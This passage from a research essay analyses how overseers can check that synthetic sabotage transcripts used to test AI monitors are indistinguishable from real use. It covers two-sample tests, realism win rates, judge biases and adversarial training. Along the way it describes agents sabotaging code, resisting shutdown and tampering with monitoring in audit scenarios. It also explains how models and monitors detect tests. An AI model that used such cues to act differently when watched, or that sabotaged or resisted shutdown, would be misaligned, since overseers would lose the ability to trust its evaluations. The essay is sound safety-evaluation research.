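*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows a related limit inside models. The gap between a model's behaviour in evaluation and in deployment is limited by how much its decision-relevant internal representations reveal about which of the two it is in. Santos-Grueiro then trained models to hide that information from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. In some cases the unwanted behaviour disappeared and the probes failed as well. In others, including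 models trained to write insecure code when they saw a trigger, the behaviour disappeared but the probes could still read the information. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats a failed probe as evidence about that class of probes only, and a failed discriminator should likewise be treated as evidence only about its own class of discriminators.

### Testing with a fresh discriminator

Overseers still have to estimate accuracy from a finite number of transcripts. The standard procedure is a classifier two-sample test, which uses a classifier to judge whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe it in five steps:

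1. Label the real examples 0 and the synthetic ones 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Work out how often guessing would do at least as well, and reject the claim that the two sets match if the answer is below a chosen level, usually 5%.

The fifth step is simple because a classifier that can only guess has a ½ probability of getting each test example right. Its accuracy on n test examples is approximately normally distributed, with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). On 400 transcripts, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, and an accuracy above about 54.1% would count as evidence of a difference.

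The classifier in this test is a fresh discriminator that the generator never trained against. Another reason not to reuse the discriminator from the training loop, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab, is that it may have overfitted to particular artifacts of the generator.

The test works on text even with a very small network. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used one with a single hidden layer of 20 units to compare machine learning papers from different fields, such as neuroscience and deep learning. With test sets of 138 to 394 papers, the test detected the difference between fields in all 500 trials. When both sets came from the same field, it wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of trials.

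Lopez-Paz and Oquab's results on images are more worrying for anyone who judges realism by eye. They trained generators to produce pictures of bedrooms and faces, and ran the test on the raw pixels. Its accuracy was nearly perfect for every generator, including those whose pictures looked good, because the fakes contained faint checkerboard patterns. To rank the generators, they had to pass the images through a network trained on natural photographs, so that the test would respond only to the kinds of features such a network extracts. This is reasonable if the aim is to please human viewers. But an untrusted monitor isn't limited to those features, so the near-perfect result on raw pixels is the relevant one for synthetic attacks.

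A generator can also pass by reproducing real sessions it has memorised, since each copy will look real. Overseers can catch this by comparing its output with the transcripts it trained on and with real ones it has never seen. The two results should be similar if the generator is not copying. A large sample would also reveal memorised sessions, because they would repeat.

### Sampling error

Suppose the fresh discriminator scores exactly 50% on 400 held-out transcripts. The 95% margin of error is about 5 points, so its true accuracy could be 55%. Even if the overseers knew that no observer could do better than this discriminator, they could only promise a TV of at most about 0.10. With a 90% catch rate on synthetic attacks, they could then promise only 80% on real ones. If the 90% was measured on 200 synthetic attacks, it is uncertain by about 4 points, which lowers the promise to roughly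 76%. Reducing the margin on the discriminator's accuracy to 1 point would take about 9,600 held-out transcripts.

A failure to reject the hypothesis that the discriminator is guessing shouldn't count as a pass, because the test can miss a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the chance that the test detects one. With 400 test transcripts and the usual 5% significance level, the test has a 36% chance of missing the difference when the discriminator's true accuracy is 55%. With 1,600 transcripts, that chance falls to about 1%.

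Transcripts in the test set can't be used for training. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe a trade-off in which a flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training data, leaving less for the test, while a simple classifier needs less training data but can miss those differences. This matters most when real transcripts are scarce. A discriminator may score 50% because it had too few examples to learn a difference that a model with more training would detect easily.

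Accuracy also discards information. A transcript that the discriminator rates 51% likely to be synthetic counts as much as one it rates 99% likely. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes a test that uses the probabilities. The odds that a perfect classifier gives an example equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by a known constant, so the test approximates the most powerful one possible. Suppose only 2% of synthetic transcripts have inconsistent file lengths. The best accuracy is then 51%, which an accuracy test on 400 transcripts cannot distinguish from guessing. But about four of the 200 synthetic transcripts would get a very high probability, and the probability-based test could give those four more weight.

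### Many transcripts from one source

All these limits apply to an observer that judges one transcript at a time. A monitor that receives several transcripts known to share a source can combine weak evidence from each. Suppose it is right 55% of the time on both real and synthetic transcripts, and it receives 100 independent ones that are either all real or all synthetic. The majority of its verdicts will be right about 84% of the time. If it flagged attacks only when the majority verdict was "synthetic", it would catch about 84% of them in the test and 16% in use, although its accuracy on single transcripts seemed to limit the difference to 10 percentage points.

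How fast the evidence builds up depends on the type of clue. Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of samples needed for a given AUC at roughly 1/TV², so halving the TV distance would quadruple the number. That rate applies to faint clues. With a TV of 0.10 and ten transcripts, an observer that relies on a habit found in 55% of synthetic transcripts and 45% of real ones is right 62% of the time. With the same TV and number of transcripts, an observer that relies on a mismatch found in 10% of synthetic transcripts and never in real ones is right 83% of the time, because a single occurrence is conclusive.

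Srivastava proves that the TV between two batches of m independent items is at most 1 − (1 − TV)^m. A conclusive clue is the worst case because it reaches that limit exactly. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), which studies whether a tester can detect tampering with a deployed model, uses a simpler limit of m times TV. Both limits are zero for any m if the single-item TV is zero, but no certificate based on samples can establish that it is exactly zero. Overseers therefore have to consider how many synthetic attacks the monitor could link together. To limit that number, they could show each attack in a separate session, among real transcripts, and have the monitor keep no memory between sessions.

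Evidence also accumulates within a transcript. Santos-Grueiro warns that even weak or noisy cues may be enough when a model can combine them over time, and a coding session gives the monitor dozens of messages and tool results to combine. An accuracy of 55% on single messages therefore does not guarantee similarly low accuracy on whole sessions. The fresh discriminator has to read as much of the transcript as the monitor does.

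### Judging realism with a language model

A fresh discriminator needs hundreds of real transcripts. Researchers who study audits rarely have that many, so most of them ask a language model to judge realism without training it to do so. The realism win rate is now a common measure. To compute it, Kissane and colleagues paired each audit with each of 25 or 30 real transcripts and had the judge rank the two by realism.

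They considered two other ways to use a judge. One is the post-hoc rating, in which the judge reads a single transcript and rates it from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). It is unclear how well calibrated models are at this, and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. The ratings also clustered around a few values with large gaps between them, whereas the win rate varied smoothly from one audit to the next. This makes the win rate more useful for checking whether each small change improved realism. Still, ratings, win rates and stated awareness agreed on which audits were more realistic.

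The other alternative was a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the judge has to find one audit among many real transcripts. Overseers could make the task harder by adding more real transcripts. But agentic transcripts are long, and several together often exceeded the judge's context window or the researchers' usage limits. The real transcripts also came from a narrow range of sources, so the judge could pick the audit as the odd one out without recognising it as a test. In one comparison, the judge pointed out that the audit was much longer than the real chats, though length doesn't reliably distinguish tests from real chats. With only two transcripts, neither is the odd one out, although the judge can still use any difference it expects between tests and real use.

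Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, combine the win rate with stated awareness. Stated awareness gives only a lower bound on actual awareness, and they regard the ability to pick out the test when asked as probably closer to an upper bound. This is plausible, because a judge told that one of two transcripts is a test will look for signs it might otherwise have ignored. But the judge's accuracy is not an upper bound on total variation distance, because the same model might do better with more time to reason or after seeing a few hundred labelled examples.

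### How fragile is the win rate?

In spring 2026 Menon tested whether the win rate depends on how the transcripts are presented. Menon used Petri to generate ten audits, five in which the target could resist a shutdown and five in which it could tamper with its monitoring. The real transcripts were ten technical conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with an AI model. Two judges, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, each compared every audit with every real transcript three times in each order, so each judge made 300 comparisons per scenario.

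Both judges favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving an audit from the first position to the second raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that an audit "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but described it as a genuine research implementation when it came second.

Menon then had the same judges rate each transcript alone, three times, from 0 to 10. After averaging, no audit scored higher than any real transcript, which implies a win rate of 0%. In the direct comparisons, the audits had won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5, even with both orders weighted equally. Sonnet 4.5 could therefore barely recognise some of the audits in direct comparisons, although its individual ratings identified them all.

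Position bias explains part of the gap. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript regardless of content in some share of pairs, and otherwise always identifies the audit. The audit's win rate, averaged over both orders, will be half that share. This would account for about 4 points for Opus 4.5, most of what Menon observed, and 15 to 22 points for Sonnet 4.5, where much remains unexplained. Balancing the order is still necessary, but it only turns the bias into random error, which pulls the win rate toward 50% and makes synthetic transcripts look more realistic than they are.

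The 300 comparisons in each scenario involved only five audits and ten real transcripts, so they are far from independent. Both judges came from Anthropic. The real transcripts were chats and the audits were coding sessions with tools, so the judges may have responded partly to the difference in format. The ratings are unlikely to be due to chance, though. If real and synthetic transcripts were alike, the probability of all five audits ranking below all ten real transcripts would be 1 in 3,003.

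Menon's results are compatible with the case that Kissane and colleagues made against ratings. Kissane and colleagues objected that a rating means little by itself, since a judge may give a real session a 2. Menon compared ratings with one another, and a ranking can be perfect even if every number is too low. Overseers could therefore collect ratings for both kinds of transcript and calculate the AUC. This would avoid position bias, although ties would be common if the ratings cluster. Menon recommends using the win rate alongside other measures.

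An average win rate of 50% can also hide obvious fakes. Suppose half the synthetic attacks are so untidy that the judge always picks them as the real transcript, and the other half are so neat that it never does. The average is 50%, but an observer that flagged both extremes could identify every fake. A win rate well above 50% also means the fakes can be distinguished, because reversing the judge's answers gives an accurate discriminator. Overseers should check each transcript's win rate as well as the average.

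The win rate also loses its meaning once someone uses it to select transcripts, because some of those selected will have won by luck against the particular real transcripts used for comparison. When Ahlqvist and colleagues picked the most realistic of several attempts at an audit, they used one set of real transcripts to select it and another to calculate the win rate they reported.

An untrained judge has only general ideas of what tests look like. It hasn't learned the patterns of this particular generator, such as a test suite that always takes 2.00 seconds. A fresh discriminator can learn these patterns from labelled examples, and a monitor can learn them if it has seen many of the overseers' synthetic attacks.

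## What should fakes be compared with when there are no real attacks?

A discriminator for synthetic attacks should learn from real attacks, but overseers rarely have any. They have plenty of harmless sessions. If they use those as reference transcripts, the discriminator will learn to recognise attacks rather than fakes.

Suppose one real session in 10,000 contains an attack, and the generator's attacks match real ones perfectly. The generator puts an attack in every transcript, so it is 10,000 times as likely as real use to produce any given attack transcript. Given equal numbers of real and synthetic transcripts, the best possible discriminator therefore assigns each attack transcript a 1 in 10,001 probability of being real, and it classifies 99.995% of all transcripts correctly. If the reference transcripts contain no attacks, it classifies every transcript correctly. The overseers would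 conclude that the generator had failed, although nobody could tell its attacks from real ones.

Training then rewards the generator for the wrong behavior. If the only reward is realism, the generator can raise its score from about 0.0001 to nearly 1 by leaving out the attack. If the overseers also require a working attack, as in the loop for the invoice edit, the generator can no longer do this, but almost every successful attempt scores close to 0. Only attacks that the discriminator overlooks score higher, so the generator learns to write attacks that a small model tends to miss. Subtle attacks are useful in a test, but a catch rate measured only on them is a poor estimate of the catch rate on the mix of attacks that a real agent would attempt.

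Ahlqvist and colleagues saw a similar effect without training a generator. They had a model repeatedly criticise each step of an audit so that the auditor could make it look more like real use, and judges scored how closely the audit still followed its seed. For GPT-5.5, that score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one audit, the target monitored emissions at a power station and could alert the regulator. Originally, the station was about to file a falsified report, and a director had ordered the target to stand down. In the revised version, emissions were within the permit, nobody was filing anything false, and the manager was available to talk. The revision was more believable, but it no longer tested what GPT-5.5 would do under pressure.

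This drift can be limited. Realism also rose in the audits that stayed close to their seeds, and much of GPT-5.5's steep drop came from using it to write the criticisms. About 9% of its criticisms mentioned the audit's specific goal, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. When Opus 4.8 wrote the criticisms instead in a ten-seed trial, the audits followed their seeds more closely again.

### Separating the task from the surroundings

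A judge that recognises a synthetic attack may be responding to the harm (a task tell) or to a flaw in the simulation (an environment tell). Souly and colleagues tried to measure the two separately, in these steps:

1. They logged the UK AI Security Institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reconstructed the sessions.
2. A language model summarised each session as a task.
3. They ran those tasks in two simulators, standard Petri and their improved version, which imitates Claude Code's system prompt and tools.
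4. They ran sabotage scenarios in the same simulators. In these, the target worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had a chance to undermine safety research, for example a project to make a model less inclined to preserve itself.
5. They asked models which of two transcripts came from a test, or loaded one transcript into a model's context and asked whether it had been a test.

This gave them three of the four possible combinations:

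| | Real surroundings | Simulated surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | Logged Claude Code sessions | The same tasks, re-run |
| Chance to sabotage | None available | Sabotage scenarios |

Comparing the two cells in the top row shows the effect of the surroundings alone. The best judge in this comparison reached the 62% accuracy mentioned earlier, and most did worse than chance. When asked about one transcript at a time, models labeled the re-run tasks as tests about as often as the real sessions. In the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 judged the improved simulator's transcripts less test-like than standard Petri's in 74% of comparisons. But these scenarios still stood out from the real sessions, and the models often mentioned in their reasoning that the situations were sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues conclude that they had mostly dealt with the environment tells but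 that task tells remained.

The conclusion is plausible, but the design can't fully support it because the cell for real attacks is empty. The sabotage scenarios differ from the real sessions in both task and surroundings. If the simulator made more mistakes in the sabotage scenarios, perhaps because they were more elaborate, those mistakes would look like part of the task's effect.

The agent in the transcripts also varied, since Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real sessions while each judge produced its own simulated transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed that the choice of agent can affect judges' scores. Six models judged real coding sessions written by each of the six. All six judges found Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use, and which model wrote a session explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. Writing style seemed to matter more than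 the kinds of tasks users had brought. The effect remained even when the judge rewrote up to the last nine messages of each session. Overseers should therefore make sure that the same model wrote the agent's part in both the fakes and the reference transcripts. Otherwise the discriminator may just learn to tell two models apart.

A later and stricter comparison found that many details of the environment still give fakes away. Ahlqvist and colleagues took 50 real Claude Code sessions by AI safety researchers, gave an auditor the first message of each, and had it re-create what followed. They compared each re-creation with the original session. When Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each judged their own transcripts, no single technique raised the realism win rate to 20%.

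Comparing the same re-creations with all 50 real sessions, regardless of task, raised the best win rates to 33% for Sonnet 4.6 and 29% for Opus 4.8. Sessions on different tasks differ in many ways unrelated to realism, and these differences probably distract the judge from flaws in the simulation that are easier to see when the task is the same. This may also be part of why Souly and colleagues found so little, although their judges were older models too.

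By the formula given earlier, a 20% win rate means the total variation distance, averaged over tasks, is at least 0.37. None of these sessions contained an attack. If the surroundings of synthetic attacks were only as realistic as these sessions, then 53% is the highest catch rate on real attacks that a 90% catch rate in the test could guarantee, even if the attacks themselves were perfectly realistic.

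### Judges take harm as a sign of testing

Kissane and colleagues first compared their audits with 25 of one author's own Claude Code sessions. These were real, but the stakes were much lower than in a typical audit, so a judge could do well by assuming that the more harmful transcript was the audit. To make that assumption less useful, they built a second set of 30 real transcripts. Ten were Claude Code sessions, ten were WildChat conversations in which the user wanted something harmful, and ten were WildChat conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

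They then had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of these real transcripts, still telling it that one of each pair was a test. It judged the Claude Code sessions the most realistic, followed by the conversations with vulnerable users and then the harmful conversations. Format may partly explain the gap between coding sessions and chats, but it can't explain why the harmful conversations did worse than those with vulnerable users, since both came from WildChat. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so the bias varies between models.

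The judge had to choose one transcript from each pair, so it may have had only a slight preference. When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answered real harmful requests from WildChat without being asked about testing, they mentioned a possible test only about 1% of the time. The rate at which harm makes a model suspicious in real use is probably between 1% and the forced-choice rate.

The bias limits how much realistic surroundings can help. In one of Kissane and colleagues' scenarios, a coding agent learns that a newer model will replace it and has a chance to block the shutdown. The audits almost never won against the mixed set of real transcripts, even when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tools and code. Rewriting the seed to be more plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials as well raised it only to 19.3%.

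It also means 50% is the wrong target when the reference transcripts are harmless. Suppose real attacks would win 20% of comparisons with harmless sessions because the judge is biased against harmful transcripts. A perfect synthetic attack would then also win 20%. A generator that reached 50% would have made its attacks look less harmful than real ones, so training it to that point would make the test worse. Without real attacks, overseers can't know whether the right number is 20% or 5%. The harmful WildChat conversations give a rough idea, but in those the user misbehaves, not the agent, and the agent usually has no tools.

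### Clues that real attacks share

A test can still be valid even if judges treat harm as evidence that it is a test. Souly and colleagues argue that a clue does no damage if it is as common in real use as in tests. If every real attack and every synthetic attack contains harm, the harm multiplies p(x) and q(x) in the discriminator's formula by the same factor and cancels out of the score.

For the catch rate, synthetic attacks should therefore be compared with real attacks. How easily a judge separates synthetic attacks from harmless sessions is irrelevant to the catch rate.

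The argument depends on synthetic and real attacks having the same mix of types. Suppose 80% of synthetic attacks remove a permission check and 20% leak a password, while among real attacks the shares are 30% and 70%. A monitor that flags every removed check and ignores every leak will catch 80% of attacks in the test but 30% in use, even if each synthetic transcript is flawless. Overseers could correct for this by weighting their results by the real shares, but they would need a record of real attacks to know those shares.

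The two mixes would also be unlikely to stay the same for long, because an agent that wants its sabotage to succeed has a reason to avoid anything that resembles a known test. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to models, so there is no real use for those tests to match.

Overseers could try to remove the task tell by making the attack less blatant, but this changes what they measure. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' audits, the target was a shopping assistant on a darknet drug market. When the system prompt said so openly, Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. When the prompt read like ordinary e-commerce software and the user wrote like an ordinary customer, Sonnet 4.6 ran the search and returned a ranked list of sellers, then objected one turn later. It may have been less suspicious of a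 test, or slower to notice the harm. The result can't distinguish these explanations, because the second version both looked less like a test and made the harm less obvious.

### Other references, and what they assume

One remedy is to tell the discriminator what the task was. It then estimates the probability that a transcript is real given the task t:

D*(x | t) = p(x | t) / (p(x | t) + q(x | t)).

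This removes any advantage from knowing which tasks are common in tests. It works well if overseers have real sessions for each task, but it is harder to apply to attacks. If the description mentions only the late due dates, the discriminator can still identify the fake by the missing permission check. If it mentions the missing check too, there may be no real transcripts with that description, and p(x | t) is unknown. The discriminator will still produce a score based on what it learned from harmless tasks, but overseers will have no data to check whether the score is right.

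Matching pairs by content is a more direct way to do the same thing. For the invoice attack, overseers could search for real sessions in which an agent removed a permission check for a good reason, such as moving it to another file, or removed it by mistake. If the reference transcripts contain such edits too, a missing check no longer identifies the fakes. This assumes that the rest of the session looks similar whether the edit was honest or sabotage, and in some ways it won't. An agent that moved the check openly would probably say so in its closing message, while the saboteur in the invoice example mentions only the dates. A discriminator could learn that difference and penalise the generator for writing a realistic saboteur.

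Real records of agents misbehaving would be a closer comparison. Li and colleagues' collection of real sessions includes some in which agents took unauthorised actions, went beyond what they were asked to do, or deleted data. These are useful because the setting is real and the agent itself is at fault. But an agent that deletes a folder without asking isn't necessarily hiding anything, so the records may be a poor guide to covert sabotage.

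Outside researchers have even less data, because companies seldom share their users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) suggests using real conversations to complement written test prompts, which can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Real conversations avoid the artificial setting of written prompts, but attacks are still rare in them.

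Another option is to give up on comparing whole attacks. Overseers would certify the simulator's surroundings on harmless tasks, where reference transcripts are plentiful, and assume that the result carries over. Total variation distance shows how much they would be assuming. Split each transcript into the attack and everything else. Then

TV of whole transcripts ≤ TV of the surroundings + average TV of the attack, given its surroundings.

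A test on harmless tasks can estimate the first term on the right if the simulator does equally well when there is an attack to write, but it gives no information about the second. Suppose the surroundings have a TV of 0.05 and the monitor catches 90% of synthetic attacks. If the attacks themselves matched, the monitor would catch at least 85% of real ones. But if 30% of real attacks are of a kind the overseers never thought of, and the rest match, the second term is 0.30 and the guarantee falls to 55%.

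Even the first term may not carry over from ordinary tasks to attacks. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two techniques, one that revised each of the auditor's steps and one that ran the target inside real agent software. In coding audits, most of them high-stakes, combining the two gave the highest win rate for all five target models. In re-created ordinary tasks, the combination did not consistently beat the better single technique. Overseers who chose a simulator by its results on ordinary tasks could therefore have picked the wrong one for attacks. A missing permission check may also lead a monitor to examine a transcript more closely and find a mismatch in file lengths that it would have missed in a harmless session.

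Planting the attack in a real session avoids some of this, because everything before the edit is real. The rest of the session still has to be consistent with the edit, including later test results and any file the agent reads again.

### Where real attacks exist

Network defenders have a milder form of the same shortage. Malicious traffic is rare, but they have recorded enough of it to train on some and hold some back. In *Adversarial Red Teaming and Imbalance Correction in Heterogeneous NIDS*, Lara-Gutierrez, Fernandez-Gago and Onieva used adversarial training to generate traffic for network intrusion detection systems (NIDS). Each record describes one connection with a few dozen numbers, such as its duration and the number of packets.

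A failure called class leakage is another form of the missing-reference problem. When one discriminator handles all traffic, nearly all the real traffic in its training data is harmless, so it learns to associate real with harmless. The generator's attacks then drift toward normal traffic. Labelling each record with its type doesn't solve this if harmless traffic still dominates the training data.

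To fix this, they trained a separate generator and discriminator for each type of traffic. In one dataset, they trained the botnet discriminator on 1,966 real botnet records and none of the nearly 2.3 million harmless ones. On a measure of the distance between generated and real values, where 0 is a perfect match, the separate models averaged about 0.009 on that dataset, compared with more than 0.284 for a single shared model.

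Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues also trained intrusion detectors on synthetic traffic and tested them on the 30% of real records they had kept out of training, a check that overseers of AI agents can't run. Neither the distance nor this test certifies that the traffic is realistic. The distance compares one feature at a time, so it would miss an unrealistic combination of ordinary values, and a detector can learn something useful from fakes that another observer would easily recognise.

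The approach also stops working where attacks are rarest. Two kinds of attack in the same dataset had only 11 and 36 records, too few for the test on held-out data. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a discriminator is prone to memorising when it has fewer than about 0.8d² examples, where d is the number of features. This dataset has 78 features, so the threshold is 4,868 examples. The rule comes from small networks trained from scratch, and a pretrained language model would probably need fewer. But a coding transcript is far more complicated than 78 numbers, and overseers may have fewer than 11 real attacks of any kind.

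Microsoft had less data when it used language models to write security logs of attacks. It compared the synthetic logs with logs from attacks that researchers had staged. A judge checked whether each expected event appeared, and the matching was deliberately lenient, so "forfiles.exe" could match an entry with the program's full path. That works for confirming that the right events are present, but it is too lenient for testing realism, because a missing path is the kind of detail that shows a log is fake. Microsoft found that its synthetic logs still differed noticeably from real ones in paths, command-line arguments and service names. It then tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for inexact matches. It also expanded hundreds of training examples into thousands by rewording them and varying the details, but concluded that the method would need much more labelled data.

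Overseers could borrow from both fields. Records of people sabotaging software would supply real attacks, but using them assumes that AI agents attack in similar ways. The records would also lack the system prompt, tool calls and closing message of an agent's session, so overseers would have to put the records and the fakes in a common format, perhaps only the code edits, before giving them to a discriminator. Staging an attack would keep the full format. The overseers could instruct an agent to make the invoice edit in a real codebase with real tools, then remove the instruction from the transcript. Almost everything around the attack would be real, but a model that sabotages code on request may go about it differently from one that does so for its own reasons.

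## Has the loop been made to work with language models?

Adversarial training has made simulated users harder to tell from real ones, but a fresh discriminator can still recognise many of them. An early attempt, *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017), rewarded a small network for dialogue replies that passed as human, but the network's output deteriorated sharply after a few hours of training. Low scores marked its replies as bad without indicating what a good one looked like, so the researchers steadied the training by also having the network learn directly from human replies.

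### Realistic prompts in unrealistic audits

The failed loop for user prompts mentioned earlier followed the standard design closely. Both models began as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight chat model. The generator took a short description of a real prompt from WildChat as input and generated a prompt to match. The discriminator took the description and the prompt as input and output "real" or "fake". The generator's reward was the logarithm of the probability the discriminator assigned to "real". The two models updated in turn after every batch, and training never converged.

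This is weak evidence against the method. The researchers gave up quickly and thought the loop could plausibly work with more effort. The generator also had no warm-up on real prompts, so its early attempts may have been too easy for the discriminator to recognise. This happened in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* when the generator had no warm-up.

The researchers stopped partly because a simpler method already produced convincing prompts. They showed many pairs of descriptions and real prompts to a base model, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. They gave this model to Petri's auditor as a tool for writing the user's messages, then ran five scenarios that test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree too readily. The realism win rate of the opening message rose from 23% to 47%, but the win rate of whole audits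 did not improve.

The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the tool, the share of judgments that cited unrealistic user behaviour as a sign of a test fell from 21% to 7%. But the judge kept citing the harmful subject matter and how the conversation developed. The simulated user escalated neatly from one message to the next and probed the target's reasoning, which people in a real crisis rarely do.

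When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it still often cited harm but rarely a neat story. Harm therefore leads this judge to misclassify real conversations too, whereas the neat story is a flaw specific to the audits. A model's stated reasons may not be what drove its choice, but these fit the win rates. Better wording made single messages more convincing but did not remove a pattern that runs across thirty turns.

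A loop that scored prompts one at a time would also have missed that pattern, because no single prompt contains it. For the invoice attack, a discriminator that read only the developer's request might train the generator to write a convincing request at the start of an implausible session.

The prompt generators also did worse on text unlike their training data. When given descriptions of 45 prompts from one researcher's coding sessions, they all wrote prompts that were less realistic and matched the descriptions less well than those they wrote for WildChat.

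### Three rounds with a mental health chatbot

Zhu and colleagues got further with simulated users of Ash, the mental health chatbot. They wanted users who would expose the chatbot's failures, but ordinary language models tend to play users who are too agreeable. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 160,000 real sessions, then ran three rounds of the procedure described earlier. In each round, a new discriminator, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, scored each simulated message by how much it raised the log-odds that the session was real. The simulator then trained with DPO on pairs of better and worse messages.

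Each reward is the change in the discriminator's log-odds after one message, so the rewards in a session add up to the final log-odds minus the initial log-odds. If the estimated probability that the session is real starts at 0.5, rises to 0.75 after one message and falls to 0.44 after the next, the rewards are 1.10 and −1.34. The total is −0.24, and the message that lowered the estimate gets the negative reward. This addresses the problem of having a single score for a long text, at least for the user's messages.

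Log-odds also give more reward for the same increase when the estimate is closer to certainty. Raising the estimate from 0.50 to 0.59 earns 0.36, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 earns 2.40. Zhu and colleagues chose log-odds because they expected a discriminator's estimate to be harder to change when the discriminator is confident.

Each pair must contain one message with a positive reward to imitate and one with a negative reward to reject. This rule discards many messages, because sometimes all eight alternatives to a message make the session look more real, or all eight make it look less real. The remaining pairs always include an example with a positive reward from the discriminator, which the 2017 dialogue network lacked.

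### How realistic did the simulated users become?

The discriminators' accuracy was near-random only at the start of a conversation, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as falling from near-perfect to near-random. Against the two simulators that did best, the discriminators were right 53% to 54% of the time after one turn, 67% to 70% after five, 76% to 80% after ten and 87% to 90% after 25. Over all turns, they were right 74.0% and 76.5% of the time. These count as fresh discriminators, because each simulator had trained only against earlier ones.

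Accuracy somewhat overstates the discriminator's performance at turn 25. The other scores imply that real and simulated sessions were no longer equally common, so an observer could do better than 50% by always guessing the more common kind. But the correlation between the discriminator's verdicts and the truth was still 0.69 for one simulator and 0.79 for the other, where 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect record. Those figures imply a total variation distance of at least about 0.7 among conversations that long. If synthetic attacks were no more realistic than this, a 90% catch rate in the test would guarantee a catch rate of at most about 20% in use.

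The rise from turn to turn fits the earlier point that small clues accumulate within a transcript, and an agent's coding session is usually much longer than 25 messages.

People found the task harder. Four annotators each compared 25 pairs of sessions for every simulator, with two minutes per pair, and learned the right answer after each one. They picked out the real session 67% of the time before adversarial training and 64%, 56% and 55% after successive rounds. With 100 judgments per simulator, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. If the annotators' true accuracy had stayed the same, a change as large as the one from 67% to 55% would occur about 8% of the time.

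Zhu and colleagues tested whether realistic simulated users led to more accurate measurements, which is the most relevant result for overseers. They had GPT-5 flag problems in the chatbot's messages, such as invalidating replies or going round in circles, and compared the rate of problems in simulated and real sessions for 14 chatbots. This table gives the correlation between the two rates and the KL divergence between the mixes of problems found, where a divergence of 0 is a perfect match.

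| Simulator | Human accuracy | Correlation with real problem rates | Divergence in types of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 67% | 0.528 | 0.671 |
| Round 1 | 64% | 0.685 | 0.630 |
| Round 2 | 56% | 0.818 | 0.318 |
| Round 3 | 55% | 0.781 | 0.148 |

The trend is encouraging, but 14 chatbots are too few to establish it firmly, and each simulator came from a single training run. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.51 to 0.94 for the second round and about 0 to 0.83 for the starting model, which overlap heavily. An unmodified Llama model of the same size, prompted to play a user, reached 0.629, which is higher than the fine-tuned simulator before adversarial training.

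The rates are based on problems flagged by GPT-5, and a person who reviewed 100 real sessions agreed with only 45.2% of the problems it flagged. These errors may partly cancel when GPT-5 assesses both real and simulated sessions, but not if it treats the two differently.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether simulation could predict the result of a real experiment. The company had retrained three chatbots to reduce problems, but in simulation the rate of problems rose for all three. In real use it rose for two, from 2.71% to 3.56% and from 2.32% to 2.64%, although only the larger rise was statistically significant. For the third it fell from 1.54% to 1.42%, which could easily be chance. This supports the use of simulated users in general but is little evidence that the loop works, because the comparison used the simulator from before adversarial training.

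### Do separate rounds prevent reward hacking?

Zhu and colleagues claim that separate rounds prevent reward hacking, and their results partly test this. If the simulator had mainly learned to exploit each discriminator, its output should have become narrower, and a new discriminator should have recognised it about as easily as before.

Neither happened. Fine-tuning had made the simulator repetitive, and the adversarial rounds largely reversed that. The share of distinct word pairs in a session had dropped to 0.728 after fine-tuning and rose to 0.841 after the adversarial rounds, compared with 0.861 for real users. Later discriminators also had more difficulty with the task than the first one did.

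Other results suggest that some exploitation remained possible. The ratio of distinct words to total words is 0.483 for real users. For the generator, it was 0.382 before the loop and 0.471, 0.439 and 0.461 in the three rounds. The fluctuation between rounds could be noise or a mild version of the oscillation that affects GANs. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that improvement was uneven and say they used the strict filter to limit overcorrection. They also state as an assumption that the rewards reflect realism and not exploitable artifacts, which the discrete rounds were supposed to ensure.

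The length of each round probably matters more than whether training is split into rounds. A simulator that trains briefly on fixed pairs, starting close to its previous version, can't change enough to do much damage. With more pairs or a weaker penalty for drift, it could learn more of the discriminator's mistakes before a new discriminator corrected them. Three successful rounds are also too few to show that thirty would be safe.

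### Retraining the discriminator every 25 steps

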